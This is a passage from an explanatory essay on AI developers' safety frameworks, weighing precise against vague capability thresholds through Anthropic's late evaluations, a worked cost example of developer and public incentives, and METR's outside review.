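Anthropic's experience is the best argument against writing precise tests early. After a year under its first policy, the company reported that it had missed the three-month deadline for one set of evaluations by three days. It had also replaced some of the tests named in the policy with ones it considered better, although the policy might have required an amendment first. It judged that neither lapse had made its models much less safe. In the next version, it stopped naming tests in advance and extended the deadline to six months because the shorter one had encouraged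 rushed work.

Benchmarks go out of date quickly, so a framework that named its tests in 2023 might have been useless by 2026. The critic of OpenAI's self-improvement threshold nevertheless proposes halting development once a model can succeed half the time at tasks that would take a person two months. This test is much clearer than a "generational" improvement, but someone would still have to choose the tasks, and there may be very few two-month tasks to test a model on.

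Precision also makes missed requirements easy to detect. Anthropic's review could report that the evaluations were three days late because the policy specified when they were due. If it had required them "regularly", Anthropic would have had no missed deadline to report.

A developer that applies a vague threshold honestly may still apply it differently from the way the public would. Suppose that treating a safe model as dangerous would cost the developer 10 in lost sales. Treating a dangerous model as safe would cost society 100, but the developer would bear only 5 of that. The public would want safeguards whenever the chance that the model is dangerous is above

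10 / (10 + 100) = 9 percent.

The developer would want them only above

10 / (10 + 5) = 67 percent.

If a rival were about to launch a similar product, delay might cost the developer 30 instead of 10. The developer would then want safeguards only above 86 percent, even though the public loses little when a rival takes those sales. The developer and the public could agree on all the evidence and still make opposite decisions about any model that falls between the two figures.

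The wording of a framework can narrow this gap without naming a single test. OpenAI asked whether it could rule out a critical capability in Astra, a standard that calls for action even at a fairly low probability. Anthropic's affirmative case worked similarly. Under version 3.4, the threshold for automated research is met "if we determine" that one of its two conditions holds, so a doubtful case does not meet it. Anthropic's November announcement shows that the company will sometimes make that determination early, but the wording does not require it to.

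Developers could also leave the tests open and let someone else judge the results. METR's review shows that this is practical, since an outside group read the confidential evidence and publicly disagreed with Anthropic about how close it was to the threshold. The example is limited because Anthropic could remove non-public information from what METR published, though METR could disclose any removals, and because METR had no power to stop anything.

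Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the danger depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold back a model when something looks wrong. Anthropic's policy recommends that third parties eventually decide which safety arguments are adequate, but neither California's law nor New York's gives anyone that power.
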